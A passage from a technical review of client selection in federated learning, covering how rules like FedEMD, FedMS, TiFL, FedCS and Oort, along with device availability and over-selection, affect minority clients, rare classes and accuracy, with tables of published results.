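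The preprint attributes the late rise to the falling learning rate and to the growing importance of small improvements in single classes. It also reports that the values of two or three mavericks were close to average from early on. Huang and colleagues still consider an average value unfair because they think a client's credit should match its share of the data. A maverick with 62% of the round's data and an average value gets 20% of the credit.

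### Selecting mavericks early: FedEMD

Huang and colleagues found that selecting a maverick in every round hurt accuracy in the long run. Their alternative, FedEMD, selects mavericks often at the start and rarely later. It uses the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

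1. Before training, each client reports how many examples of each class it has. The server adds these up to get the global distribution.
2. The server computes each client's global distance, g_i, between the client's distribution and the global one. This stays fixed.
3. After each round it adds the participants' class counts to a running total and computes each client's current distance, c_i, from that total.
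4. In round t it draws clients with probabilities proportional to exp(g_i − tβc_i), where β is a small constant.

At first the global distance dominates, so the maverick, whose data are the least typical, has the highest probability of selection. The current distance counts for more as the round number t grows, and it penalises the maverick because its data are atypical. If the maverick's two distances exceeded those of other clients by equal amounts, its advantage would end at round 1/β. This is round 111 for β = 0.009, one of three values that worked on Fashion-MNIST, and round 10 for β = 0.1, at which the server selected the maverick too rarely.

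Huang and colleagues found that FedEMD works best when the maverick's selection probability, averaged over training, is close to 1/N for N clients. Uniform selection gives the same average, so FedEMD mainly changes when the maverick takes part. The maverick's selection probability also declines toward zero regardless of how well the model performs on the rare class. It is therefore surprising that the convergence theorem for FedEMD, which assumes strongly convex losses, has no lasting error from biased selection.

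The main experiment measures how many rounds each method needed to reach 99% of random selection's accuracy, with one maverick and a limit of 200 rounds. Results are averages over three runs. FedProx changes local training instead of selection, FedFast selects from clusters of similar clients, and the Shapley-based rule draws clients in proportion to their Shapley values.

| Averaging and dataset | Random | FedProx | TiFL | FedFast | Shapley-based | FedEMD |
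|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | 133 ± 44 | 118 ± 9 | 111 ± 22 | >200 | 147 ± 53 | 99 ± 25 |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | 144 ± 51 | 135 ± 21 | 140 ± 9 | >200 | 103 ± 56 | 131 ± 37 |
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 141 ± 6 | 164 ± 15 | 147 ± 11 | >200 | 184 ± 9 | 140 ± 15 |
| Plain, STL-10 | 122 ± 50 | 186 ± 4 | 125 ± 58 | 171 ± 17 | 190 ± 3 | 96 ± 5 |
| By size, MNIST | 72 ± 29 | 51 ± 8 | 84 ± 38 | >200 | 49 ± 3 | 40 ± 6 |
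| By size, Fashion-MNIST | 111 ± 38 | 92 ± 12 | 146 ± 38 | >200 | 80 ± 40 | 80 ± 11 |
| By size, CIFAR-10 | 143 ± 26 | 144 ± 39 | 120 ± 9 | 174 ± 10 | 132 ± 27 | 107 ± 11 |
| By size, STL-10 | 180 ± 1 | 179 ± 6 | >200 | 153 ± 35 | 181 ± 11 | 95 ± 3 |

FedEMD was slower than Shapley-based selection on Fashion-MNIST with plain averaging, tied with it there when the server weighted by dataset size, and was fastest in the other six settings. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, FedEMD was only one round faster than random selection. The gaps are clearest on STL-10 with size weighting. The table measures speed in terms of overall accuracy, so it does not show how well the final models recognised the maverick's class.

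FedEMD also requires clients' class counts, which many federations would not share. A clinic's counts, for example, reveal which diseases it treats. Clients could also report false counts, and Huang and colleagues assume that all clients are honest. Tsai and colleagues reject self-reporting because it exposes private information and because clients could lie.

### Valuing each class separately

The server can compute Shapley values for each class without using label counts. FedMS, the method of *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, measures how much each client improves validation accuracy on each class and gives more weight to the classes that the model recognises worst. These scores determine each client's probability of selection. After each round, the server averages only the subset of returned models that gives the highest total accuracy over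 all classes.

The researchers tested it with 50 clients, five per round, of which two were mavericks owning one class each:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedMS | 82.9% ± 0.5 | 64.8% ± 0.5 |
| Power-of-choice | 74.5% ± 0.7 | 61.7% ± 0.3 |
| S-FedAvg | 74.0% ± 0.5 | 61.5% ± 0.3 |
| GreedyFed | 73.9% ± 0.2 | 59.9% ± 0.1 |
| FedEMD | 73.8% ± 0.2 | 62.7% ± 0.1 |
| FedAvg | 73.8% ± 0.1 | 60.9% ± 0.1 |

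A model that never recognises the two rare digits can get at most about 80% on MNIST, so the model trained with FedMS must have learned something about them. The models trained with the other rules probably learned little about them, since FedAvg, S-FedAvg and FedEMD reached similar accuracy with and without the mavericks. FedEMD's poor result here conflicts with its fast convergence on MNIST in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of experiments used different numbers of mavericks and may have used different values of β.

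FedMS needs validation examples of every rare class. It also rewards any client that appears to hold a rare class, and the researchers warn that attackers could pretend to hold one.

### Accuracy tiers

A server can also measure accuracy for groups of clients. *TiFL* (Chai, Truex and colleagues, 2020) sorts clients into tiers by how quickly they respond. In each round, the server picks one tier and draws clients from it at random. The adaptive version tests the global model on the clients' own data and gives tiers with lower accuracy a higher chance of selection. Each tier also has a limited number of credits and cannot train again once they run out.

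*Maverick Matters* wrongly describes the rule as favouring higher accuracy, whereas the 2021 preprint describes it as favouring lower accuracy. It is therefore unclear which version produced the TiFL column in the table above.

Unlike the rules that reward good scores, TiFL should help minority clients, but only weakly, because a tier's accuracy is an average. Suppose a tier has ten clients, and the model is right 80% of the time for nine of them and 40% of the time for the tenth. The tier's accuracy is 76%, close to that of a tier at 80%. Even if the server chooses this tier and draws five of its clients, the tenth client takes part only half the time.

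### Closeness to the global model

Some rules reject models that differ too much from the others. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Efficient Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) argues that when clients' data differ, some updates are outliers that slow convergence, so the server should remove them. One rule it describes, CMFL, counts the parameters whose signs differ between a client's model and the global one. *S-VOTE* (2025) applies a similar idea without a server. Each client accepts only models whose cosine similarity to its own is at least μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities and τ is a constant.

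Suppose nine models have a similarity of 0.9 and the tenth, from a client with unusual data, has 0.2. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the tenth model is exactly three standard deviations below the mean. The rule rejects it unless τ is −3 or lower.

FedPNS, which *FedDiverse* (2025) describes, uses the direction of client gradients instead. It flags clients whose gradients slow down the combined update and selects them less often afterwards. In the running example at w = 0.3, a round with nine majority clients and one minority client moves w down while the minority client pulls it up, so FedPNS would flag the minority client. The downward move is correct at that point, but if the server then stops selecting minority clients, w continues past the optimum of 0.1 to 0.

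*Emulating Full Participation* describes rules that select similar clients less often because their updates add little. The CKA rule that Halleryd and colleagues tested is one of these, so its poor accuracy is not evidence about rules that favor similar clients.

### When exclusion helps

Whether to exclude a client with a low score depends on why the score is low. Tsai and colleagues selected ten of 100 clients per round and averaged their results over ten runs. In these experiments, excluding clients whose data covered few classes lowered accuracy, while excluding clients with wrong labels raised it.

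The effect on speed is less clear, because Tsai and colleagues report that including the clients with few classes took more rounds but later write that it sped up convergence. The wrong labels affected three or five of the ten classes. In an earlier test with wrong labels in seven classes, the model did not learn at all, whereas extreme label skew only slowed learning.

Their selection rule combines the Quality Score with a Fairness Score that grows the longer a client goes unselected. The server shortlists the clients with the highest Fairness Scores and lengthens the shortlist when Quality Scores vary widely, so that high-quality clients can still be included. Quality therefore takes priority in those cases. Tsai and colleagues chose this as the cautious option because wrong labels bring no benefit, but they acknowledge that it may be the wrong choice under label skew. The rule would then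 tend to pass over clients with few classes, although including them improved accuracy. They tested the Quality Score but not the complete rule.

### Telling rare data from bad data

Local loss, accuracy on a test set, Shapley value and similarity can give a client with rare data the same score as a client with wrong labels. Removing suspicious clients can therefore undo efforts to help minority clients. Wu and colleagues tested a method on skin images that favours clients with a large generalisation gap. It reached 48.0% accuracy on the worse-served type of image, but adding a standard method for correcting wrong labels cut this to 22.7%.

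FedPCA compares a client's loss with a dispersion score, which ignores the labels and measures how far apart the model places clusters of the client's examples in its internal features. If the model handles the inputs well, the clusters are far apart and the loss should be low. High loss and low dispersion suggest data that the model handles poorly, which is typical of a rare-data client. High loss despite high dispersion suggests that the labels are wrong. The server uses both measurements to sort the clients into three groups, drops or partly relabels the data of the suspicious group, and gives more weight to clients with low dispersion.

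Between 10% and 20% of clients held noisy images representing rare data. In the settings below, another 20% of clients for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the medical images had entirely random labels. The table shows accuracy on the type of image for which it was lower. H-nobs, a competing method, was given the number of clients with mislabelled data.

| Dataset | FedAvg | H-nobs | FedPCA, dropping suspicious clients |
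|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.0% ± 6.2 | 74.6% ± 1.3 | 79.8% ± 1.1 |
| Brain scans | 74.4% ± 1.1 | 77.5% ± 0.6 | 80.2% ± 0.4 |
| Skin images | 37.8% ± 4.2 | 47.4% ± 1.2 | 54.4% ± 1.0 |

This is good evidence that a server can separate unusual images of common classes from wrong labels. However, the tests included no mavericks, and the main tests put wrong labels only on clients with common data. If a client has a single class, its examples all look alike, so its dispersion would probably be low whether its labels were right or wrong. The server might therefore mistake a mislabelled client for one with rare data.

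Two papers look for better signals than loss. *FedRG* (2026) uses the geometry of the model's features because loss can mislead in both directions. Neural networks eventually memorise wrong labels, which then have low losses, while difficult examples with correct labels keep high ones. *FedSIR* (2026) identifies clients with clean labels from the structure of their features for each class, then uses those clients as a reference to relabel the others' data. If only one client holds a class, no other client can provide that reference.

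Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, check each label with a model that was not trained on it, so that memorisation cannot make a wrong label look right. This restores trust in ambiguous examples with correct labels. Their method beat the strongest of 15 alternatives by 2.8 to 6.2 percentage points on image and brain-scan data, and kept its lead with 10 to 100 clients. How much it helps a maverick depends on whether the checking model was trained on other examples of the maverick's class.

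All these signals compare a client with a reference such as other clients, a validation set or the model's predictions. If a single clinic labels some scans as a disease that nobody else has recorded, the server needs evidence from outside the federation, such as a few scans with confirmed diagnoses, to determine whether the disease is real or the clinic is consistently wrong. The same input can also have different correct labels on different clients, as in the running example, and then a minority client's correct labels look like errors when compared with the predictions of a model trained on the majority.

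## Exclusion caused by slow or unavailable devices

Some servers rank clients by loss or data quality, but the large phone systems that Google and Meta have described choose phones more or less at random. The server can choose only from phones that are available at that moment, and it uses an update only if it arrives in time. Random selection can therefore exclude the same people round after round.

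### A phone's path through one round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones, which then handled about 10 million active devices a day.

1. The phone becomes eligible. It needs a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, and it can start only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi.
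2. It checks in with the server. Tens of thousands of phones may do so in the same time window. The server draws a few hundred at random and tells the others when to try again.
3. It downloads the current model and the training instructions.
4. It trains on its own data. If the owner picks it up, unplugs it or leaves the wi-fi network, training stops.
5. It uploads its update. If the reporting window has already closed, the server rejects the update.

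For one group of phones, Bonawitz and colleagues logged nearly 1.5 million training sessions. About 75% succeeded, 2% were interrupted, and in 22% the phone finished training but the server rejected the result because it arrived late. The log omits phones that never became eligible to train, because those phones never contact the server.

The time of day also affects which phones take part. In a mostly American population, the number of participating phones varied by a factor of four over 24 hours, with more at night, when phones are idle and charging. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) notes that this variation can disadvantage phones that are available only at the quietest or busiest hours. For example, a round that needs 130 phones can't start if only 100 are connected. Each phone has a 33% chance of selection if 400 are connected, but only a 1.3% chance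 if 10,000 are.

These problems mainly affect phones and similar devices, since hospitals and companies are nearly always reachable.

### Why the server drops the slowest phones

When a server waits for every selected phone to finish training, the slowest phone determines how long the round lasts. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021), which describes Meta's system, reports that training times on phones spanned more than two orders of magnitude. With 1,000 phones per round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone took to train.

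Servers therefore over-select, inviting more phones than they need and closing the round once enough have reported. If the server needs M updates and expects a fraction d of phones to fail, Kairouz and colleagues give the number to invite as M/(1 − d). For 100 updates and a 10% failure rate, that is about 111 phones. Google's system typically invited 130, although only 6% to 10% dropped out. The extra 20 or so let the server finish without waiting for the slowest phones. If it accepts 100 updates out of 130, 77% of the invited phones succeed, close to the 75% in Google's log.

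Closing a round after the first M reports favours phones with good connections, fast processors, little other work to do and small datasets, an effect Kairouz and colleagues call survival bias. If two identical phones hold 50 and 500 examples, the second needs about ten times as long to train, so it is more likely to be late. A phone can also drop out because the operating system stops training that uses too much memory.

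The effect on minority clients depends on how closely a device's speed is related to its data. Suppose 10% of a large population of phones are minority clients like those in the running example, and the server invites 130 phones and keeps the first 100 to respond. On average, 13 of the invited phones belong to the minority. If speed is unrelated to data, 23% of minority phones are late, the same as for other phones, and the minority still supplies 10% of the updates. If 40% of minority phones are late, the minority's share falls to 7.8% and its loss rises from 0.405 to 0.425. If minority phones are always the slowest, all of them are late, and the minority disappears from training even though the server invites phones at random.

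### Choosing clients that can meet a deadline

A server can also predict which clients will be slow and leave them out in advance. *Client Selection for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Resources in Mobile Edge* (Nishio and Yonetani, 2018) proposed such a rule, FedCS, for phones on a cellular network.

1. The server asks a random set of clients about their signal quality, computing capacity and amount of relevant data.
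2. From the answers, it estimates how long each client would take to train and to upload.
3. It repeatedly adds the client that would lengthen the round least, and skips any client that would push the round past the deadline.

The aim is to collect as many updates as possible before the deadline. Clients upload one at a time, but one can train while another uploads. Apart from any extra time for sending out the model, adding client k therefore lengthens the round by

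upload time of k + max(0, training time of k − time already scheduled)

Suppose the deadline is 100 seconds and many phones can train in 20 seconds and upload in 10. The first phone adds 30 seconds and each later one adds 10, so seven fit in 90 seconds. A phone that needs 40 seconds to upload always adds the most time, so the server considers it last, when too little time remains. Slow training is less of a disadvantage because it can overlap with other phones' uploads. But a phone that needs 100 seconds to train can never meet this deadline, whatever other phones are available.

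FedCS tends to penalise clients with weak signals more than those with slow processors. Signal strength depends partly on distance from the base station, so FedCS could exclude people by where they live. Nishio and Yonetani simulated 1,000 clients across a cell with a 2 km radius and found that FedCS finished training in much less time than the original protocol.

*Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (2019) notes that FedCS remains vulnerable to differences between clients' data, and *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that it may favour better devices whose data do not represent the population. Tahir, Chen and Nilayam (2022), in *FedSS*, illustrate this problem with an example of four clients, two of which FedCS always excludes. In their simulation with 20 clients, FedCS was about 26% faster than their own rule, which gives clients of every speed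 a turn. However, their version of FedCS invited eight clients and kept the first five updates, so the simulation tested over-selection more than deadlines.

A fixed deadline also works poorly when network speeds change. *A Survey on Participant Selection for Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Soltani, Haghighi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that resets the deadline each round and shortens training by up to 50% compared with a fixed deadline.

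Some selection rules use a device's training record instead of its speed. *A Robust Federated Learning Framework for Undependable Devices at Scale* (2024) uses past behaviour to estimate how likely each device is to complete its training. It warns that choosing only the most dependable devices makes participation more uneven than random selection does. A device also has no record until it has taken part at least once.

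### Oort's combined score for loss and speed

Oort does not exclude slow clients outright but lowers their scores. It multiplies the loss score U_k, the number of examples times their root mean square loss, by a penalty for slowness:

Util(k) = U_k × (T / t_k)^α if t_k > T, and U_k otherwise

Here t_k is the time client k needs, T is the preferred length of a round and α sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments in *Oort* used α = 2. Clients that finish before T get no bonus, since finishing early does not shorten the round.

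With α = 2, a client that takes twice the preferred time T keeps a quarter of its score. A minority client with a phone that slow needs four times the loss of an equally large client on a fast phone to get the same score. More data raises a client's score as long as the client still finishes within T. If a client is already slower than T and spends most of its time on training, doubling its data doubles U_k but cuts the penalty factor to a quarter, so its score halves.

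A safeguard called the pacer relaxes the penalty over time. If the participants' total loss score over the last 20 rounds is lower than over the 20 rounds before, the server increases T, so slow clients with high losses have a better chance of being selected later in training. Without the pacer, final accuracy was 2.4% to 3.1% lower, because the server kept choosing fast clients that had little left to contribute. Excluding slow clients can therefore reduce overall accuracy. The simulation combined real images with device measurements from separate sources, so it can't show whether owners of slow phones have different kinds of photographs.

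Oort also disadvantages slow clients when it chooses among those it has never tried. It reserves 90% of places for untried clients at first and eventually about 20%, and it prefers the faster ones. With these settings, 100 places per round and 14,477 clients, as in one of its image experiments, Oort would try about 6,000 clients (41%) in 200 rounds, while random selection would reach about 75%. Most of the clients Oort had not yet tried would be slow.

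Developers can make Oort's participation more even by giving a weight f to a second score, which is higher for clients that have done less work so far. The researchers tested this on the image data:

| Selection rule | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in rounds per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% | 0.39 |
| Oort, f = 0 | 5.8 | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, f = 0.25 | 6.1 | 62.4% | 5.10 |
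| Oort, f = 0.5 | 13.1 | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, f = 0.75 | 25.4 | 58.6% | 0.65 |
| Oort, f = 1 | 30.1 | 57.2% | 0.31 |

The variance in participation under unmodified Oort was nearly 17 times that under random selection, but Oort was much faster and more accurate. When Oort's participation was as even as random selection's, its accuracy was the same. Average accuracy thus improved as participation became less even, but these figures don't show whether rarely selected clients shared in the gain.

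### Traces from 136,000 phones

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, measured how uneven participation becomes under everyday phone use. Through a keyboard app, they recorded when 136,000 phones were charging, locked or on wi-fi during one week from 31 January 2020. They replayed these traces in a simulator that follows Google's protocol and by default selects 100 available phones per round. They had less data on speed: they timed three phone models, matched more than a thousand others to them, and collected connection speeds from 30 volunteers.

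The phones trained models for four tasks. One used images of handwritten characters (Femnist), and another used images of celebrities' faces (Celeba). The other two predicted the next word, one in Reddit comments and one in text typed in the keyboard app (M-Type). For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran an idealised setting in which every phone was always available and had the same mid-range hardware.

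On average, 11.6% of the selected phones failed to return an update each round, even with the deadline that made training fastest. They trained too slowly, had poor connections or were interrupted. Of the interruptions, 46% happened because the owner used the phone, 37% because the phone stopped charging and 18% because the network changed.

Participation was much more uneven than in the idealised setting, where all phones were always available. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in the idealised setting. When the model reached its target accuracy, after 6 to 24 hours, more than 30% of phones had never taken part. In the idealised setting, every phone had taken part within 12 hours.

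Yang and colleagues then removed one kind of difference at a time. Differences in hardware caused most of the failures after selection. On M-Type, they caused 14% of phones to fail, compared with 2.5% for differences in availability. But availability caused most of the uneven participation and most of the loss in accuracy. On M-Type, it reduced accuracy by 9.5%, compared with 0.4% for hardware. A phone that fails after selection can take part in a later round, but one that is rarely idle, charging and on wi-fi at the same time is seldom selected.

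This may also explain why FedProx, which lets slow phones do less work, hardly helped. Only 51% of phones had taken part by the time its model reached the target accuracy.

The realistic setting reduced accuracy by a relative average of 0.5% on Celeba, 2.3% on Femnist, 4% on Reddit and 9.2% on M-Type. The M-Type model predicts fewer than one word in ten correctly, so its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

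Yang and colleagues also tested q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to devices with higher loss to even out accuracy across devices. Its advantage over FedAvg shrank under realistic conditions. In the table, variance is in units of 0.0001, and worst-10% accuracy is the level that a tenth of devices fall below.

| Dataset and setting | Variance, FedAvg | Variance, q-FedAvg | Reduction | Worst 10%, FedAvg | Worst 10%, q-FedAvg |
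|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femnist, idealised | 213 | 157 | 26.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Femnist, realistic | 203 | 159 | 21.7% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| M-Type, idealised | 19 | 17 | 10.5% | 2.33% | 2.33% |
| M-Type, realistic | 16.2 | 15.6 | 3.7% | 2.27% | 2.33% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that q-FedAvg can't correct the bias in which devices are selected. This is reasonable, since the method can only reweight devices that take part. But the results don't show that uneven participation harmed the worst-served devices, whose accuracy under FedAvg was the same or almost the same in both settings. The best-served tenth lost more, falling from 97.2% to 94.9% on Femnist, which made the overall spread smaller.

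The experiment's design may explain this. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned a phone trace to each client's data, so the clients that never took part had the same kinds of data as those that did. In real deployments, participation could be related to data, and the harm would then fall on particular groups.

Random matching was checked on M-Type, where the text and the traces came from the same population of users. The difference between matching each phone's text with its own trace and matching them at random was small compared with the gap between the idealised and realistic settings. This supports random matching for estimating overall performance in that app. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because a large drop in performance for 1% of users would barely change the overall result.

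### Whether slow phones hold different data

Meta's measurements show that such a loss can occur. Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model on nearly 100 million Android phones and found a very high correlation between being slow and having many training examples. They compared three ways of training by the model's perplexity after one million client updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

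| Method | All clients | Clients at the 75th percentile of data volume | Clients at the 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all selected phones | 68.4 | 66.6 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Over-selecting by 30% | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 55.7 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Over-selection made training seven times as fast, but it raised perplexity by 7% for clients as a whole and by 53% for those with the most data. A small change in who took part was enough to cause this harm, as the cumulative distributions with and without over-selection differed by at most 6.6 percentage points.

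Every group in the table had worse predictions with over-selection, even though a measure of evenness would show an improvement. Heavy users had much better predictions than others when the server waited for every client, and about the same when it did not.

These heavy users are not necessarily minority clients. Their text probably differs from other users' text, though, because otherwise leaving some of them out should not have hurt them so much more than it hurt other users. Huba and colleagues did not examine the text.

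In asynchronous training, phones send their updates whenever they are ready, and the server changes the model after about every 100 updates. It gives less weight to updates that started from an old version of the model. Slow phones no longer compete for places in a round, and the mix of participants was almost the same as when the server waited for everyone. The lower perplexity is only partly due to this mix, because the asynchronous server also changed the model much more often. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations, where over-selection dropped clients with large datasets and asynchronous training included them.

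Even when Meta's system waited for all selected phones, it did not reach everyone. Phones had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network to take part, and the system stopped any that trained for more than four minutes. The 53% therefore measures only the effect of over-selection, not any further effect of these conditions.

Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning* that users' devices and data are also tightly linked in real recommender systems, although most earlier methods assumed that they were independent. In simulations that included the link, the effect of an optimisation on fairness could be up to 41 times as large as in simulations that left it out. The exact ratio depends on how they measured fairness, but the result casts doubt on tests that assign phones to data at random, including most of those by Yang and colleagues.

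The measurements by Google, Meta, and Yang and colleagues date from 2019 to 2021. Phones and networks have changed since then, so the proportions may differ today.

### What is known about income and region

It is plausible, and often assumed, that these conditions exclude poorer people, who may have older phones and less access to wi-fi, but none of these studies recorded users' incomes. Tahir and colleagues state that memory and network quality are directly linked with socioeconomic status, and cite Kairouz and colleagues among their sources. In discussing bias caused by the system, Kairouz and colleagues say only that language models may over-represent groups with good connections or expensive phones.

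Slowness is also a poor indicator of income. A phone can be slow because it is cheap or because its owner types a lot, and the correlation Huba and colleagues found is between slowness and the amount of data.

There is slightly more evidence on region. Bonawitz and colleagues remark that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network, but they give no figures. Yang and colleagues tracked phones belonging mainly to people in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The phones' availability patterns resembled those Google had reported, but the study did not compare regions.

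As a safeguard, Google tested each finished model in live trials against alternatives before releasing it, and Bonawitz and colleagues had not seen biased participation cause a problem. Live trials can include people whose phones never train. Evaluation within the federated system usually can't include them because, as Kairouz and colleagues note, it tends to run on the same platform as training and has similar biases. But a trial that reports only averages can miss poor results for a small group, so a developer would need to break down the results by phone model, connection type and country.

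## Effects on accuracy, fairness and generalisation

A client that never trains usually still receives the finished model. How well the model works for that client depends on how similar its data are to the data of the clients that did train. The server cannot measure this if it tests the model only on participating clients.

### New data and new clients

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat the participating clients as a random sample from a larger population. They compare the model's loss on the examples those clients trained on (F_train), on new examples from the same clients (F_new), and on clients that never took part (F_unseen). Two differences then separate two kinds of error:

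out-of-sample gap = F_new − F_train

participation gap = F_unseen − F_new

The out-of-sample gap is ordinary overfitting, caused by the model partly memorising its training examples. The participation gap is the extra error on unfamiliar clients. It is zero if all clients' data come from the same distribution, so it also indicates how much clients differ. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) adds the two gaps to get the total generalisation error. It also notes that some earlier work confusingly calls the out-of-sample gap "participation error".

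Measuring both gaps requires holding out some clients entirely, for example 20%, and some of the data of every remaining client. Holding out only clients mixes the two gaps together, while holding out only data misses the second. Yuan and colleagues did both on six tasks. The handwriting data (EMNIST) and the two text datasets were already divided by writer, role or user. For the photographs (CIFAR), they built clients by grouping images that looked alike.

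| Task | Accuracy on training examples | New examples, same clients | Unseen clients | Participation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
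| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |

The participation gap is smaller than the out-of-sample gap on every task except the digit task. When the researchers pooled the participating clients' data and trained centrally, the participation gap was between 0.4 and 4.3 points, about as large as under federated training, so it comes from the missing clients rather than from federated training itself.

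Yuan and colleagues also conclude that unseen clients have a longer tail of poor results. On the digits, accuracy at the fifth percentile was 100% for clients that had taken part and 91.7% for those that had not. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a client gets 91.7% with one mistake in twelve digits. On the other five tasks, the gap at the fifth percentile was between 0.1 and 2.0 points, and on four of them it was smaller than the average gap. The evidence for a longer tail is therefore limited to handwriting.

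### Random absence and systematic exclusion

Yuan and colleagues chose the unseen clients at random, so these gaps measure the effect of missing training by chance. Systematic exclusion can produce much larger gaps. If a random 20 of the 100 clients in the running example never train, the expected participation gap is about 0.001, since the other 80 usually include a similar proportion of minority clients. If the ten minority clients never train, the gap is 0.5. A small published gap therefore doesn't show that a selection rule is harmless to the clients it leaves out.

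Two further experiments bear more directly on selection because they varied how many clients took part. In the first, accuracy on unseen clients rose as more clients took part, and the participation gap tended to shrink. In the second, Yuan and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed on the digits. The settings ranged from 5% of clients training on 128 examples each to 80% training on eight each. The model did better on both participating and unseen clients when more clients shared the training. Repeatedly choosing the same clients therefore lowers accuracy, even if those clients have plenty of data.

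Many common test set-ups would miss this. When Yuan and colleagues used the Dirichlet method to divide the same digits among clients by class, the participation gap almost disappeared, although the class proportions were more uneven than in the natural data. They attribute this to the split, which makes each client's examples of a class a random sample of that class, so a few clients are enough to cover it. Real writers each have their own style, so a few of them may not cover a class. Experiments that simulate only label skew therefore probably understate what excluded clients lose, except when those clients hold a class that hardly any other client has.

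### A population that the clients do not represent

Yuan and colleagues assume that the clients come from the population the model will serve. Xie, Su and Mi (2026) drop this assumption in *Beyond Non-IID*. In their setting, a central learner needs a model for a target population and holds a small sample of its data, but the clients' data may be quite different. Morishita's distinction between enrolment and participation also concerns this mismatch, but Xie and colleagues ask how client selection can reduce it.

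They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients. In the harshest test, the target images came from four classes that only four clients held, and the other 16 clients held the remaining six classes. In the other tests, they gave the target and every client its own random mix of classes. They compared random selection and power-of-choice with their own rule, which estimates each client's influence on the target:

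| Setting | Clients per round | Random selection | Power-of-choice | Influence-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients hold the target classes | 4 | 14.8% ± 12.1 | 62.8% ± 15.7 | 79.3% ± 0.6 |
| Strong skew (α = 0.1) | 5 | 68.3% ± 13.5 | 52.0% ± 17.5 | 92.8% ± 0.5 |
| Moderate skew (α = 0.5) | 5 | 83.3% ± 3.0 | 79.8% ± 3.3 | 85.4% ± 1.1 |
| Weak skew (α = 2) | 5 | 85.1% ± 1.0 | 84.5% ± 1.0 | 85.5% ± 0.5 |

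The ± figures give the fluctuation over the last ten rounds, not the variation between runs, which may be larger. Xie and colleagues report results for the strong-skew setting with five clients twice, and random selection reached 68.3% in one and 56.5% in the other.

The first row covers the case where the people a model is meant for are a minority of the clients. Under random selection, 38% of rounds include none of the four relevant clients, and the final model is almost useless for the target. Power-of-choice does much better, presumably because neglected clients have high losses. Under strong skew, however, it does no better than random selection, because every client has its own unusual mix of classes and a high loss no longer indicates that a client holds the classes the target needs.

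The influence-based rule works as follows.

1. The available clients train and upload their models.
2. The learner averages them and measures the loss on its sample of target data.
3. It removes each client's model from the average in turn and measures the loss again. A client whose removal raises the loss gets a higher weight.
4. It averages the m models with the highest weights.

About 50 target examples were enough for this, while ten were too few. But the rule loses a main advantage of client selection, because all available clients train and upload before the server chooses between them. It also protects only the people whom the sample represents. If a minority is missing from the sample, the server will tend to discard the clients that could have helped that minority.

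### Accuracy on rare classes

Many real datasets are long-tailed, with a few common classes making up most of the data and many other classes having few examples. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Local Real Data with Global Gradient Prototypes for Classifier Re-Balancing*, created long-tailed versions of three image datasets by keeping fewer images in each successive class. In the version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100, the largest class has 5,000 training images, while the three smallest have about 140, 80 and 50, which together make up about 2% of the training set.

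The researchers trained FedAvg in two settings. In one, ten clients all took part in every round. In the other, the server drew ten of 50 clients at random. They tested on equal numbers of images per class and reported separate results for the rarest 30% of classes:

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Rare classes, all clients | Rare classes, 10 of 50 clients | All classes, all clients | All classes, 10 of 50 clients |
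|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 96.1% | 89.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| MNIST | 100 | 82.2% | 74.4% | 92.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67.9% | 52.0% | 76.2% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 55.3% | 24.0% | 68.4% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 29.2% | 2.6% | 59.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 36.3% | 29.7% | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8.5% | 5.7% | 33.3% | 22.1% |

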